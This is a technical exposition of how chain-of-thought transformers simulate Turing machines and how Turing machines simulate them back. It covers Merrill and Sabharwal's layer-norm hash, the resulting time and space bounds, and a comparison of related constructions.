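A Turing machine may take any number of steps, but a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. With a chain of thought, a transformer can use one forward pass for each machine step. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that one token per step is enough. For every Turing machine that runs for at most t(n) steps, with t(n) at most polynomial, they construct an idealised transformer that simulates the computation in t(n) tokens and then prints the machine's output, one symbol per token.

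The tape is hard to simulate because a token comes from a fixed vocabulary and its vector has room for only a few numbers of O(log N) bits, so neither can hold a tape with thousands of cells. Instead of storing the tape, the transformer records in each token what changed in one step, and computes the symbol under the head from these changes. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe this as three operations: add up the past moves to find the head's position, find the most recent earlier step when the head was there, and read the symbol that the machine wrote then.

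Pérez and colleagues used a similar design in 2021, but their network had an encoder as well as a decoder, and its position vectors had to contain i, 1/i and 1/i². Merrill and Sabharwal's version uses only a decoder and works with or without position vectors.

### What each token records

The machine has a read-only input tape, k work tapes and an output tape. A step token lists the state the machine enters, the symbol it writes on each of the k + 1 writable tapes, and the move of each of the k + 2 heads (−1 for left, +1 for right). A start token records the initial state, with blanks for the symbols and 0 for the moves.

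The vocabulary depends only on the machine, not on how many steps it runs. A machine with 10 states, 4 tape symbols and one work tape gives 10 × 4² × 3³ = 4,320 possible tokens.

A marker, $, is at position 0, the input is at positions 1 to n, and the start token is at position n + 1. The token for machine step s is at position n + 1 + s, so a run of t steps uses t tokens, not counting the start token and the output.

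At the latest token, the network already has the current state, because the token contains it. It still needs the symbol under each head.

### From averages to a head position

The tape head's position is the sum of its moves. Attention computes averages, which are enough here. One attention head attends equally to all earlier tokens, using each token's recorded move as its value, or 0 for $ and the input tokens. Under the strict mask, position i has i earlier tokens, so this head outputs s/i, where s is the sum of the moves before token i. A second attention head uses the marker to compute 1/i.

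The machine writes before it moves, so two different cells matter at each token. If d is the token's own move, then:

- s is the cell that received the token's symbol;
- s + d is the cell under the head now.

Each tape needs its own averaging attention head, but all of these heads work in the same layer. Each head averages the moves in parallel instead of adding them one by one, so the required depth does not grow with the length of the history.

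The denominator is still a problem. Suppose the head is on cell 7 at token 20 and again at token 50. The averages are 7/20 = 0.35 and 7/50 = 0.14, so the same cell has two different numbers. Multiplying each average by its token position i would recover 7, but the feedforward network can only add, scale by fixed weights and replace negative numbers with zero.

### The layer-norm hash

Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and then divides the vector by its length. For two numbers x and y, they define the layer-norm hash as

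φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y) / √(2x² + 2y²).

The entries add up to zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing, and the simpler kind of normalisation that skips this step works just as well. The hash of a single number x is φ(x, 1), written φₓ:

φₓ = (x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2x² + 2).

For x = 7, the square root is √100 = 10, so φ₇ = (0.7, 0.1, −0.7, −0.1).

The hash ignores a common denominator. The vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) is 1/i times (x, 1, −x, −1), and its length is also 1/i times as great. Dividing by the length cancels the factor, so φ(x/i, 1/i) = φₓ for every positive i. In the example:

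- Token 20 has (0.35, 0.05, −0.35, −0.05), with length 0.5.
- Token 50 has (0.14, 0.02, −0.14, −0.02), with length 0.2.

Both divisions give (0.7, 0.1, −0.7, −0.1). The hash keeps the direction of the point (x, 1) and discards its distance from the origin.

The hash also lets attention test whether two numbers are equal. The dot product of two hashes is

φ_q · φ_k = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)).

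Multiplying out the brackets gives (q² + 1)(k² + 1) = (qk + 1)² + (q − k)². If q = k, the last term is zero and the dot product is 1. Otherwise, the denominator is larger than the numerator, so the dot product is below 1. For cells 7 and 8, it is 57/√3,250, or about 0.99985.

(*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* divides by √(x² + 1) instead. Equal numbers then have a dot product of 2, but the test works in the same way.)

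### Normalising a chosen part of the vector

An ordinary layer normalises a token's whole vector, which would break the hash. Suppose the vectors at tokens 20 and 50 each also contain the entries 1 and −1 for some other purpose. Their lengths are then 1.5 and about 1.43. After normalisation, the first entry is 0.23 at token 20 but 0.10 at token 50, so the two hashes of cell 7 no longer match.

Merrill and Sabharwal therefore allow the layer to multiply the vector by a matrix M before normalising it:

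projected pre-norm(v) = layer-norm(Mv).

Here M picks out s/i and 1/i and arranges them as (s/i, 1/i, −s/i, −1/i), with zeros elsewhere. Standard layers apply their trained scaling factors only after normalising, so those factors cannot remove the influence of the other entries.

The proofs often require several hashes at once, so they use a layer that normalises several projections separately and joins the results. This layer is only a shorthand, since Chiang showed that k + 1 layers with projected pre-norm can simulate one layer with k separate normalisations. Each of the first k layers computes one normalised piece and stores it. The last layer reads all the pieces together. Each piece has length 1, so normalising them jointly only divides them by √k, which the weights can correct for.

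The same projections give the hash of the head's current cell. There are three candidates, (s − 1)/i, s/i and (s + 1)/i, and all of them are fixed combinations of s/i and 1/i. The network hashes all three and keeps the one that fits the token's move. If a flag f is 1 for the right candidate and 0 for the others, the expression

max(0, v + 2f − 1) − f

equals v when f = 1 and 0 when f = 0, for any v between −1 and 1. Every entry of a hash lies in this range, so adding up the three results leaves the right hash.

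### Finding the latest symbol in a cell

Each token now has two hashes for every writable tape. The hash of s is the token's label and serves as the attention key. The hash of s + d is the query, which attention compares with earlier labels to find those that match the cell under the head. The value contains the recorded symbol and a copy of the label.

If the machine has written to the cell several times, several tokens have a score of 1, and only the latest holds the current symbol. To select it, the network subtracts a penalty that shrinks as j, the position of the earlier token, grows. Yang and colleagues list a tie-breaking recipe that uses a penalty of 1/(j + 1), but this would be far too large here. Suppose the head is on cell 99, which the machine last wrote at token 200, and the machine wrote cell 100 at token 9,999. The dot product of the two cells' hashes is only about five billionths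 below 1, while the penalties differ by about 0.005, so the network would return the symbol from cell 100.

The penalty has to shrink at least as fast as the gap between neighbouring hashes. For cells i and i − 1, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that the gap is at least 1/(2i⁴). They need a number of about this size, although the layers have no direct way to multiply 1/i by itself. They get one by subtracting fractions that are almost equal:

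- 1/(i − 1) − 1/i = 1/(i(i − 1)), which shrinks like 1/i².
- Taking differences again gives 2/(i(i − 1)(i − 2)), which shrinks like 1/i³.
- A third round gives 6/(i(i − 1)(i − 2)(i − 3)), which shrinks like 1/i⁴.

Written out, the third difference is

1/(i − 3) − 3/(i − 2) + 3/(i − 1) − 1/i.

One layer with four attention heads can compute it. The first head averages over all earlier tokens and gives $ the value 1, which yields 1/i. The other three heads skip one, two and three tokens at the start, respectively, and give the value 1 to the first token they include, which yields 1/(i − 1), 1/(i − 2) and 1/(i − 3). The layer then combines the four numbers with fixed weights.

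Merrill and Sabharwal divide the result by 100 and call the quotient f(i). For i up to 4, where the formula fails or is too large, they set f(i) to 1/1,000 minus a tiny multiple of i. Then f(i) always decreases as i grows and is below 1/(2i⁴) at every position.

The network stores f(j) in the key as a hash too, so it subtracts f(j)/√(2f(j)² + 2), or about 0.71 f(j), from the score. For the match at token 200, this is less than 1/30 of a billionth, far too little for cell 100 to outscore the match.

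An old match still scores higher than a recent mismatch, despite its larger penalty. By token j, the head has made fewer than j moves, so it has stayed within j cells of its starting cell. The hashes of any two different cells in that range differ by at least 1/(2j⁴), which is more than the penalty at token j.

### Blank cells and the input tape

Attention always returns a value, even if the machine has never written to the cell. The network detects an unwritten cell by comparing the retrieved label with its query. If they are equal, the retrieved symbol is correct; otherwise, the cell is blank.

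This test is safe because a head moves one cell at a time, so the cells it has visited form an unbroken stretch, and a new cell lies to the left or right of all of them. The first entry of the hash, x/√(2x² + 2), increases with x, so the new cell's first entry is either smaller than those of all existing labels or larger than all of them. An average of existing labels therefore cannot equal the new cell's label.

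The difference may be tiny, but normalisation can enlarge it. If e is the difference between the two first entries, projected pre-norm turns (e, −e) into (0.71, −0.71) when e is positive and (−0.71, 0.71) when e is negative. If e is zero, both entries stay zero, because by convention a zero vector is left unchanged. Yang and colleagues' cookbook also lists amplifying signals among the uses of layer normalisation.

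The input tape is easier to read because its symbols never change and the symbol of cell j is the token at position j. That token can compute the hash of its own position, since φ(1, 1/j) = φⱼ. The query is the hash of the input head's current cell, and an extra entry in the query and key lowers the score of every token outside the input by 1. The network compares hashes as before and reads a blank if the head has left the input.

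### Applying the transition rule

The transformer now has the state and the symbol under each head, and a feedforward network uses them to look up the machine's response in a table. For a machine with 10 states, 4 symbols and 3 tapes, the table has 10 × 4³ = 640 rows. The output layer turns the response into the next token, which becomes part of the text, and the process starts again.

Once a token contains a halting state, the network reads the symbol under the output head and prints it as an ordinary symbol instead of a step token. Each printed symbol counts as one move to the right on the output tape, so the next forward pass reads the next cell. This lets the transformer compute functions as well as answer yes-or-no questions.

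### A traced example

Suppose a machine has one work tape, which starts blank, and ignores its four-symbol input. It writes a, moves right, writes b, moves left and reads the a, then replaces it with c and moves right. In the text, $ and the input occupy positions 0 to 4, so the start token is at position 5. An input token counts as having written a blank to cell 0.

| Position i | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
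| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
| Symbol written | Blank | a | b | c |
| Move | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average of earlier moves | 0/5 | 0/6 | 1/7 | 0/8 |
| Cell that received the symbol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell under the head now | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Position of the latest match | 4 | None | 6 | 7 |
| Symbol read | Blank | Blank | a | b |

At position 6, the tape head has just reached cell 1. Every earlier token has the label φ₀ = (0, 0.71, 0, −0.71), but the query is φ₁ = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). The retrieved label doesn't match the query, so the network reads a blank, and the machine writes b and moves left.

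At position 7, the average of the earlier moves is 1/7. Adding the token's own move gives 0/7, so the head is back on cell 0. The input tokens, the start token and the token that wrote a all have the right label. The penalty decides between them:

| Position of the match | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f(j) | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.00017 |
| Score | 0.99929 | 0.99965 | 0.99988 |

Position 6 has the highest score, so the network reads the symbol a. The token that wrote b is not a candidate because its label is cell 1.

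The step at position 8 shows why the hash is necessary. The token looks for cell 1 with the fractions 1/8 and 1/8, but the matching token has 1/7 and 1/7. Both pairs hash to (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), so the network finds the b.

### What fails under the ordinary mask

Under the ordinary causal mask, the averaging head also counts the token's own move, so it returns the tape head's position after the move. If the network uses this number as both label and query, the tokens at positions 5, 6 and 7 have the labels 0, 1 and 0. The query at position 7 is also 0, so the latest match is the token itself, and the network reads b instead of a.

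The strict mask prevents this self-match, but the label must still identify the right cell. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the label is the head's position after the token's move, while the value is the symbol the machine wrote before moving. This appears to be an indexing error. With these labels, the latest earlier token labelled 0 in the example would be the start token, and the network would read a blank. Using the sum of the earlier moves as the label, as in the trace above, fixes the proof. The strict averaging head already provides this sum.

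| Label on each token | Strict mask | Ordinary mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cell that received its symbol | a | a |
| Head position after its move | Blank | b |

With the first kind of label, the lookup works under either mask. A machine that moves at every step has always left the cell it just wrote, so the latest token's label never equals its query. The network can compute the label by subtracting the token's own move from an ordinary average. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* keeps the current cell distinct from the one just written in this way, and its lookup uses the ordinary mask.

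The ordinary mask is the more natural choice if the machine may also leave its head in place. The symbol under the head is then sometimes the one in the latest token. A strict mask excludes that token from the lookup, so the network would have to check for that case separately.

Strict masking therefore seems to be a requirement of the written proof and not of the simulation itself.

### Finite automata

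A finite automaton has no tape to write on, so its simulation is simpler. Each generated token is a state. The network only has to find the next input symbol, combine it with the current state and output the new state.

To find the symbol, the token at position i attends equally to $ and the earlier generated tokens, with value 1 at $ and 0 elsewhere. There are i − n of these tokens, so the average is 1/(i − n). An input token at position j computes 1/j from the tokens before it. The network compares the hashes φ(1/(i − n), 1) and φ(1/j, 1), which match exactly when j = i − n. The hash here only tests equality, and no ties arise because each input position occurs once.

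On the input 1 1 0, an automaton that checks whether the number of 1s is odd produces the following chain:

| Position | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State in the token | Even | Odd | Even | Even |
| Average | 1/1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Input symbol retrieved | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Next token | Odd | Even | Even | Reject |

There is no match at position 7, which means the input has ended, so the network outputs its answer. The chain has one state for each input symbol, plus the start state and the answer.

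A transformer can recognise regular languages without strict masking. The ordinary mask adds one token to each average, which changes 1/(i − n) to 1/(i − n + 1) and 1/j to 1/(j + 1). The two new values are still equal exactly when j = i − n.

A constant-depth transformer can therefore track the five cups with about n reasoning tokens, but not in a single pass unless TC0 = NC1. The tree construction needed no reasoning tokens, but it used about log n layers.

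### What t tokens can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal write CoT(t(n)) for the class of languages that transformers can recognise with t(n) reasoning tokens. Their simulation gives

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)).

With a linear number of tokens, a transformer can therefore solve every problem that a Turing machine can solve in linear time, which includes recognising all regular languages and some non-regular ones. With a polynomial number, it can solve every problem in P, including recognising context-free languages when the grammar is part of the input.

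For some problems, the simulation uses many tokens because a Turing machine moves its heads one cell at a time. Finding a path in a directed graph, for example, takes linear time on a machine that can jump to any memory cell. A Turing machine can take quadratic time, so the simulation uses about n² tokens. A transformer can attend directly to any earlier token, so it might need fewer. Merrill and Sabharwal mention this possibility but leave it open.

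Precision is a less obvious requirement. Two matches near token i can have penalties that differ by only about 1/(6i⁵), so the scores need slightly more than 5 log₂ i bits, or about 100 bits for a text of a million tokens. This is O(log N), as the idealised model requires, but the constant matters when the hashes are rounded to fit an actual number format.

### Where the proof uses each assumption

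| Assumption | Use in the Turing machine simulation | Effect of dropping it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant depth | Each step takes the same number of layers, because one average adds up all the past moves | None on the simulation, since extra layers can do nothing |
| Logarithmic precision | Storing fractions such as s/i, separating the hashes of neighbouring cells, and breaking ties | With too few bits, the network confuses cells or reads an outdated symbol |
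| Strict masking | Averaging only the moves before the current token, and preventing a token from matching itself | The ordinary mask also works if the network keeps the cell written apart from the cell under the head |
| Saturated attention | Taking exact averages, and putting all the weight on the best match even when another score is almost as high | Softmax mixes in symbols from other tokens unless the network greatly enlarges the gaps between scores |
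| Projected pre-norm | Computing each hash from chosen entries of the vector | Other entries change the hash, so labels for the same cell no longer match |

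## How a Turing machine simulates a transformer

A transformer can simulate a Turing machine by generating one token per step. The reverse simulation takes more steps. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a Turing machine can reproduce a transformer's whole chain of thought in roughly the square of the combined length of the input and the chain of thought. A transformer therefore cannot solve a problem with a given number of reasoning tokens if every Turing machine needs more time than this to solve it.

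### Two tapes and a sweep

The machine works through the text one token at a time, starting with the n input tokens and continuing with the t tokens it generates. For each attention head in each layer, it keeps one tape of keys and one tape of values. It processes token i in a layer as follows:

1. It computes the token's query, key and value from the token's current vector.
2. It appends the key to the key tape and the value to the value tape.
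3. It sweeps both tapes from left to right. For each token j on them, it computes the score of query i with key j, turns the score into a weight, multiplies value j by the weight, and adds the result to a running sum.
4. It divides the sum by the total weight, runs the feedforward network and passes the new vector to the next layer.

After the last layer, the machine computes the next token. If it still has input to read, it ignores this prediction and reads the next input token. Otherwise, it processes the predicted token next.

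Saturated attention also needs only one sweep. The machine stores the highest score so far, along with the sum and count of the values with that score, and restarts both from the new value when it finds a higher score. For strict masking, it sweeps before appending the current token's entry, so the token does not attend to itself. A Turing machine cannot jump to a distant cell, but this doesn't matter here because attention has to visit every earlier token anyway.

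Deployed models store their keys and values in a key-value cache for the same reason. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates the computation at about n² for reading a prompt of n tokens and nt + t² for generating t more.

### Counting the steps

Suppose n = 1,000 and t = 9,000. The query at token i is compared with i keys, so each head in each layer handles 1 + 2 + … + 10,000 = 50,005,000 query-key pairs (49,995,000 under the strict mask). In only about 1% of these pairs do both the query and the key come from input tokens.

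Numbering 10,000 positions takes 14 bits, and real constructions need a small multiple of that. Multiplying two 14-bit numbers by long multiplication takes about 14² = 196 bit operations. If each key had only one entry, computing all the scores for one head would therefore take about 10 billion bit operations.

In general there are about (n + t)²/2 pairs, and (n + t)² is at most 2n² + 2t². Each pair needs a few additions and multiplications of O(log(n + t))-bit numbers, which take O(log²(n + t)) steps. This gives Merrill and Sabharwal's time bound,

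CoT(t(n)) ⊆ T̃IME(n² + t(n)²),

where the tilde allows an extra factor of any fixed power of the logarithm. Logarithmic width only adds to that factor.

The proof treats the running sum as a short number, which is not quite right for Merrill and Sabharwal's arithmetic. Their transformer adds floating-point numbers exactly and rounds once at the end, and an exact sum of numbers with very different exponents can be polynomially long. The bound still holds because the machine can sort the terms by exponent before adding them and skip the long runs of zeros. Sorting adds only another logarithmic factor.

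### What each assumption saves

The table shows what happens to the time bound when one assumption changes and the others stay in place.

| Change | Time for N tokens, up to logarithmic factors |
| --- | --- |
| None | N² |
| log N layers | N² |
| N layers | N³ |
| Vectors with N entries | N³ |
| Numbers with N bits | N³ |
| No causal mask | N³ |

Extra layers multiply the number of sweeps, so looping a block log N times increases the running time by only a logarithmic factor. Wide vectors and long numbers leave the number of pairs unchanged but make each pair take longer to process. The entry for N-bit numbers assumes a fast multiplication method; long multiplication would give N⁴.

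The causal mask keeps the stored keys valid. Without it, each new token changes the vectors at all earlier positions, and with them the keys and values of every layer after the first, so the machine has to discard its tapes and start again. This raises the running time from quadratic to cubic. In the example, the number of pairs per head and layer rises from 50 million to about 333 billion. *ENTP* (Ewer, Chae and colleagues, 2024) finds the same increase from quadratic to cubic time when it compares networks with and without the mask.

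Ewer and colleagues also point out that the extra work might make the network more expressive. In their Count3 task, the network must output, after each token, how many pairs of tokens add up with the latest token to a multiple of the current length. The length changes with each token, so earlier counts are of little use. Assuming their own conjecture about how much time or memory any algorithm for Count3 requires, they show that a causally masked network of fixed width and logarithmic precision needs a number of layers proportional to n for this task.

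Uniformity gives the machine access to the weights. Merrill and Sabharwal use the same weights at every input length, so they can be built into the machine. They also require position vectors that the machine can compute in O(log n) time. For a logspace-uniform family, the machine would first have to compute the weights, which takes polynomial time but possibly more than n² + t². The simulation fails for an arbitrary family because such networks can solve undecidable problems, as Li and colleagues show.

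The machine also has to compute when to stop, so t(n) must be easy to compute. Otherwise, the final answer of a transformer that alternates between "accept" and "reject" could show whether t(n) is odd, even if no algorithm can determine this.

### Saving memory by recomputing

The sweeping machine stores a key and a value for every token. Merrill and Sabharwal describe another machine that stores only the t generated tokens. These tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so storing them takes O(t) cells. The input is on a read-only tape, which doesn't count towards space.

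To find the next token, this machine runs a complete forward pass over the text. It can do this in O(log(n + t)) space because a forward pass is in TC0, which is contained in logspace. It then adds the token to the list, erases everything else and starts the next pass.

The vectors of a whole layer would not fit in so little space, so the machine never holds them all. When it needs a number from layer 5, it computes the required numbers from layer 4 one at a time, adds each to a running sum and forgets it. Each number from layer 4 requires the same procedure in layer 3, and so on down to the embeddings. At any moment, the machine holds a few counters and partial results for each layer. The number of layers is constant, so these take O(log(n + t)) bits in total. The resulting space bound is

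CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

Saving memory this way takes more time. A vector in the last layer can depend on N vectors in the layer below, each of which depends on N more, so a pass through L layers takes about N^L steps. With N = 10,000 and three layers, that is a trillion steps per token, compared with about 30,000 pairs per head for the sweeping machine. The two bounds therefore come from different machines, and the proofs do not provide a machine that is both fast and uses little memory.

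The space bound does not depend on causal masking, because the machine recomputes every vector with or without it. Depth does affect the bound, because the machine must store partial results for each level. With log N loops, it stores them for log N levels, which takes O(log² N) bits.

### How far a given number of tokens can reach

If t is O(log n), the space bound puts every language the transformer recognises in logspace. Such a transformer cannot find paths in directed graphs unless NL = logspace. Merrill and Sabharwal thought it might still solve problems that are complete for logspace, such as finding paths in undirected graphs. This is unlikely, because a sharper bound listed by Kolaitis and Sengupta places these transformers within TC0 when precision is logarithmic. The bound holds because a threshold circuit can check all the possible chains in parallel.

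With linearly many tokens, the space bound is SPACE(n). This class lies within the context-sensitive languages, the languages generated by grammars whose rules never shorten a string. Kuroda proved in 1964 that the context-sensitive languages are exactly those a nondeterministic Turing machine can recognise in linear space.

The time bound is a further restriction. Context-free languages describe nested structures such as brackets and program code. If transformers could recognise all of them with linearly many tokens, Turing machines could do so in roughly n² steps, faster than any method known when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote their paper.

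With polynomially many tokens, the upper and lower bounds meet. For every constant k,

TIME(nᵏ) ⊆ CoT(nᵏ) ⊆ T̃IME(n²ᵏ).

Squaring a polynomial gives another polynomial, so taking all k together yields P exactly. Merrill and Sabharwal believe this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class.

The upper bound of P would still hold for transformers with polynomial depth, width or precision, or with no causal mask, if a machine could compute their weights in polynomial time. This is because every entry in the table of assumptions is polynomial. However, the equality does not imply that simulating an algorithm with a transformer is practical. If the algorithm takes n³ steps, the transformer needs a billion reasoning tokens on an input of length 1,000.

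### How tight are the bounds?

Merrill and Sabharwal describe their space bound as fairly tight. A transformer with t tokens can run any t-step Turing machine, so a smaller space bound for transformers would also apply to Turing machines. The best bound for t-step Turing machines at the time, from the 1970s, was O(t/log t) space, so proving a smaller one for transformers would have required a breakthrough.

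Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that t steps can be simulated in O(√(t log t)) space. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)*, still cites this bound for ordinary Turing machines. For a million steps, ignoring constants, Williams's bound reduces the space from about 50,000 cells to about 4,500. The space bound for transformers is still a million cells, so it may be far from tight.

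Williams's theorem doesn't directly lower that bound. A Turing machine needs about t² steps to simulate a transformer with t tokens, and the square root of t² is t, so applying the theorem this way gives a bound that is slightly worse, by logarithmic factors.

Merrill and Sabharwal also argued that the lower bound could rise from TIME(t) to at most TIME(t log t) without a breakthrough on space. The same theorem removes that obstacle, but a much larger rise would still be surprising. Each token takes only constant parallel time, so if t tokens could replace, say, t^1.1 machine steps, parallel hardware could speed up every long computation by a polynomial factor.

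Whether the time bound needs its quadratic factor is also open. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) proves that even approximating attention takes nearly quadratic time at a width of about log n, assuming a strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that the October 2026 refutation of that hypothesis also covers the strong form. The refutation removes this reason to think that attention cannot be computed faster, though it does not provide a faster algorithm.

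A better argument for the square uses random-access machines, which can jump to any memory cell in one step. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that a transformer can simulate t steps of a random-access machine with O(t log²(n + t)) tokens. The standard simulation of a random-access machine on a Turing machine takes about t² steps. If Turing machines could simulate these transformers in nearly linear time, they could also simulate random-access machines in nearly linear time, which no one knows how to do.

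This construction uses a width of about log² N and attention that selects the rightmost best match. Li, Svete and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary transformer of constant width can do the same. They achieve constant width only by adding either a recurrent layer or reasoning steps that pass on vectors as well as tokens.

### Do more tokens always help?

The square in the time bound also makes it hard to show that a slightly longer chain of thought is more powerful. A classical result, the time hierarchy theorem, says that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. Combining it with the two simulations gives

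CoT(r) ⊆ T̃IME(r²) ⊊ TIME(r^2.01) ⊆ CoT(r^2.01)

for r(n) ≥ n. This shows that some problems are solvable with r^2.01 tokens but not with O(r). It doesn't separate n tokens from n².

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, close most of this gap. They prove that for every ε > 0,

CoT(r) ⊊ CoT(r^(1+ε)),

provided that r(n) is at least n, easy to compute and reasonably smooth. Some problem is therefore solvable with n^1.01 tokens but not with any constant multiple of n.

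The proof pads the input with meaningless stars. Suppose, for contradiction, that transformers could solve with linearly many tokens everything they can solve with n² tokens, and take a problem that needs n³ tokens. An input of length 100 then needs a million tokens. Adding 1,000 stars increases its length to 1,100, and a million is less than 1,100². The problem therefore needs only quadratically many tokens relative to the padded length, so by assumption some transformer solves the padded version with linearly many.

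A new transformer can solve the original problem by writing the 1,000 stars itself, as its first reasoning tokens, and then imitating the transformer for the lengthened version. It uses a few thousand tokens in total, up to constant factors, instead of a million. So the assumed equality between n and n² tokens extends to n³.

Le and colleagues repeat this argument, each time doubling the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1. Starting from ε = 0.01, ten rounds take the exponent past 9, where the equality contradicts the time hierarchy theorem. They avoid the usual proof of hierarchy theorems, in which one machine takes another's description as input and outputs the opposite answer, because they see no natural way for a transformer to take another transformer as input.

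Their model has saturated attention, O(log(n + r)) bits of precision and the ordinary causal mask. For convenience, the proof also hides the stars from some later tokens, but Le and colleagues show that giving the stars very low attention scores has the same effect. They state that both of Merrill and Sabharwal's simulations hold in this model, although Merrill and Sabharwal require strict masking to simulate a Turing machine. The claim seems correct, because the ordinary mask also works if each token's label is the cell that received its symbol.

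The position vectors need a restriction that Le and colleagues don't state. They may contain numbers that depend on the input length, such as the number of stars. If those numbers could be arbitrary, a Turing machine might be unable to simulate the network. The numbers used in the proof are easy to compute.

A single forward pass is a special case of a linear chain, so the hierarchy theorem implies, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that some problem can be solved with n^1.01 reasoning tokens but not in a single pass. The theorem doesn't identify a natural example. For the five cups, the advantage of reasoning tokens still depends on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1.

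Le and colleagues leave open whether a logarithmic factor more tokens makes transformers more powerful, as a similar factor of extra time does for Turing machines. A nearly linear simulation of transformers by Turing machines would help, but the simulation here takes quadratic time. Their method also fails for chains shorter than the input, because writing the stars alone would use too many tokens.

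## Turing machine simulations under other assumptions

Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine keeps depth and width constant and lets precision grow, as does the earlier one by Pérez, Marinković and Barceló. Li and colleagues instead widen the vectors, and *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein) widens the vectors and adds layers. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) keeps every learned number fixed, and Li and Wang's *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) shortens the resulting chains of thought. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu) shortens them further. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) uses one softmax network for all lengths.

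In the table, the simulated machine takes T steps and uses s tape cells, where T and s are both at least the input length. The entries omit constant factors, and c is any positive constant the designer chooses in advance.

| Work | Depth | Width | Precision | Context window | Tokens per machine step | Attention | Mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pérez and colleagues | Constant | Constant | log T | T | Constant | Saturated | Ordinary, in the decoder |
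| Merrill and Sabharwal | Constant | Constant | log T | T | Constant | Saturated | Strict |
| Li and colleagues | Constant | log T | Constant | T log T | log T | Softmax with rounding | Ordinary |
| Li and Wang, one queue | Constant | Constant | Constant | s | s | Saturated | Ordinary, sliding window |
| Li and Wang, many queues | Constant | Constant | Constant | s | sᶜ | Saturated | Ordinary, sliding window |
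| Zhou and Lu | L loops | Constant | Constant | s/L | sᶜ/L | Saturated or softmax | Strict, sliding window |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | log T | log T | log log T | T | Constant | Softmax | Ordinary |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | log s | log s | log log s | s | Constant | Softmax | Ordinary |
| Jiang and colleagues | Constant | Constant | T | Exponential in T | Exponential in T | Softmax | Ordinary |

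Most of these works don't round their numbers explicitly, so Brösamle and Eckstein estimated some of the precision entries. For example, they assumed that a construction with fractions such as 1/i needs about log T bits.

### Why something has to grow

Suppose everything is fixed, including the number of recent tokens that determine the next one. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of ten, there are only 1,024 possible windows, so some window must repeat within 1,024 steps. The network then generates the same tokens as before, in an endless loop, so it cannot carry out a computation that takes more than 1,024 steps and then stops.

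The window also has to hold the machine's memory. A token from a fixed vocabulary carries a constant number of bits, so storing s tape cells takes about s tokens, unless the network keeps other information between tokens.

A longer window makes it harder to find the right token. The constructions solve this with higher numerical precision, wider vectors, more layers or a position encoding that changes with s. Jiang and colleagues' construction avoids looking up individual tokens but needs far more tokens.

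### Comparing cells with longer numbers

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló use an encoder that reads the whole input without a mask and a decoder that then generates one token per Turing machine step. The decoder attends to both the encoder's vectors and its own earlier tokens.

Their position vectors contain i, 1/i and 1/i², and their attention score is −|q · k| instead of q · k. The highest score therefore goes to the key whose product with the query is closest to zero. Let a be the cell under the head at token i, and let cⱼ be the cell that received token j's symbol. Averaging past moves gives a/i and cⱼ/j, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. From these values the network can form the vectors

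q = (a/i + 1/(3i²), −1/i) and k = (1/j, cⱼ/j),

whose product is

q · k = (a − cⱼ + 1/(3i)) / (ij).

If the cells match, this is 1/(3i²j), which gets closer to zero as j grows, so attention selects the latest match. If they differ, the product is at least 2/(3i²) away from zero, which is farther than any match. Suppose the query at token 50 is for cell 7, which the machine wrote at tokens 20 and 30, and the machine wrote cell 8 at token 49. The scores are about −0.0000067 for token 20, −0.0000044 for token 30 and −0.00041 for token 49, so attention selects token 30.

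The entry i lets the decoder find an input symbol by its number, because the dot product (1, −i) · (j, 1) = j − i is zero only when j = i.

This comparison is simpler than the layer-norm hash, but it depends on the absolute value in the score, which ordinary attention doesn't have. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid the absolute value and the encoder, but need projected pre-norm.

### Writing one gate per token

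Li and colleagues simulate Turing machines by way of circuits. Pippenger and Fischer showed that a machine that runs for T steps can be converted into a circuit with about T log T gates. The transformer then writes the value of one gate per token, so a million machine steps take about 20 million tokens, ignoring constant factors.

The position vectors hold the circuit. The vector at position i describes gate i + 1, because the forward pass at position i produces the next token. Suppose a circuit has two inputs, gate 3 inverts input 1, and gate 4 computes the AND of input 2 and gate 3. On the input 0 1, the network writes 1 for gate 3 and then 1 for gate 4. The circuit can have any depth, because every value the network writes is available as a token in the next pass.

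The drawback is the size of the position table. Brösamle and Eckstein put the total parameter count at about T(log T)², or roughly 400 million for a million steps. Most of the other constructions store the machine's transition rule once, however long the machine runs.

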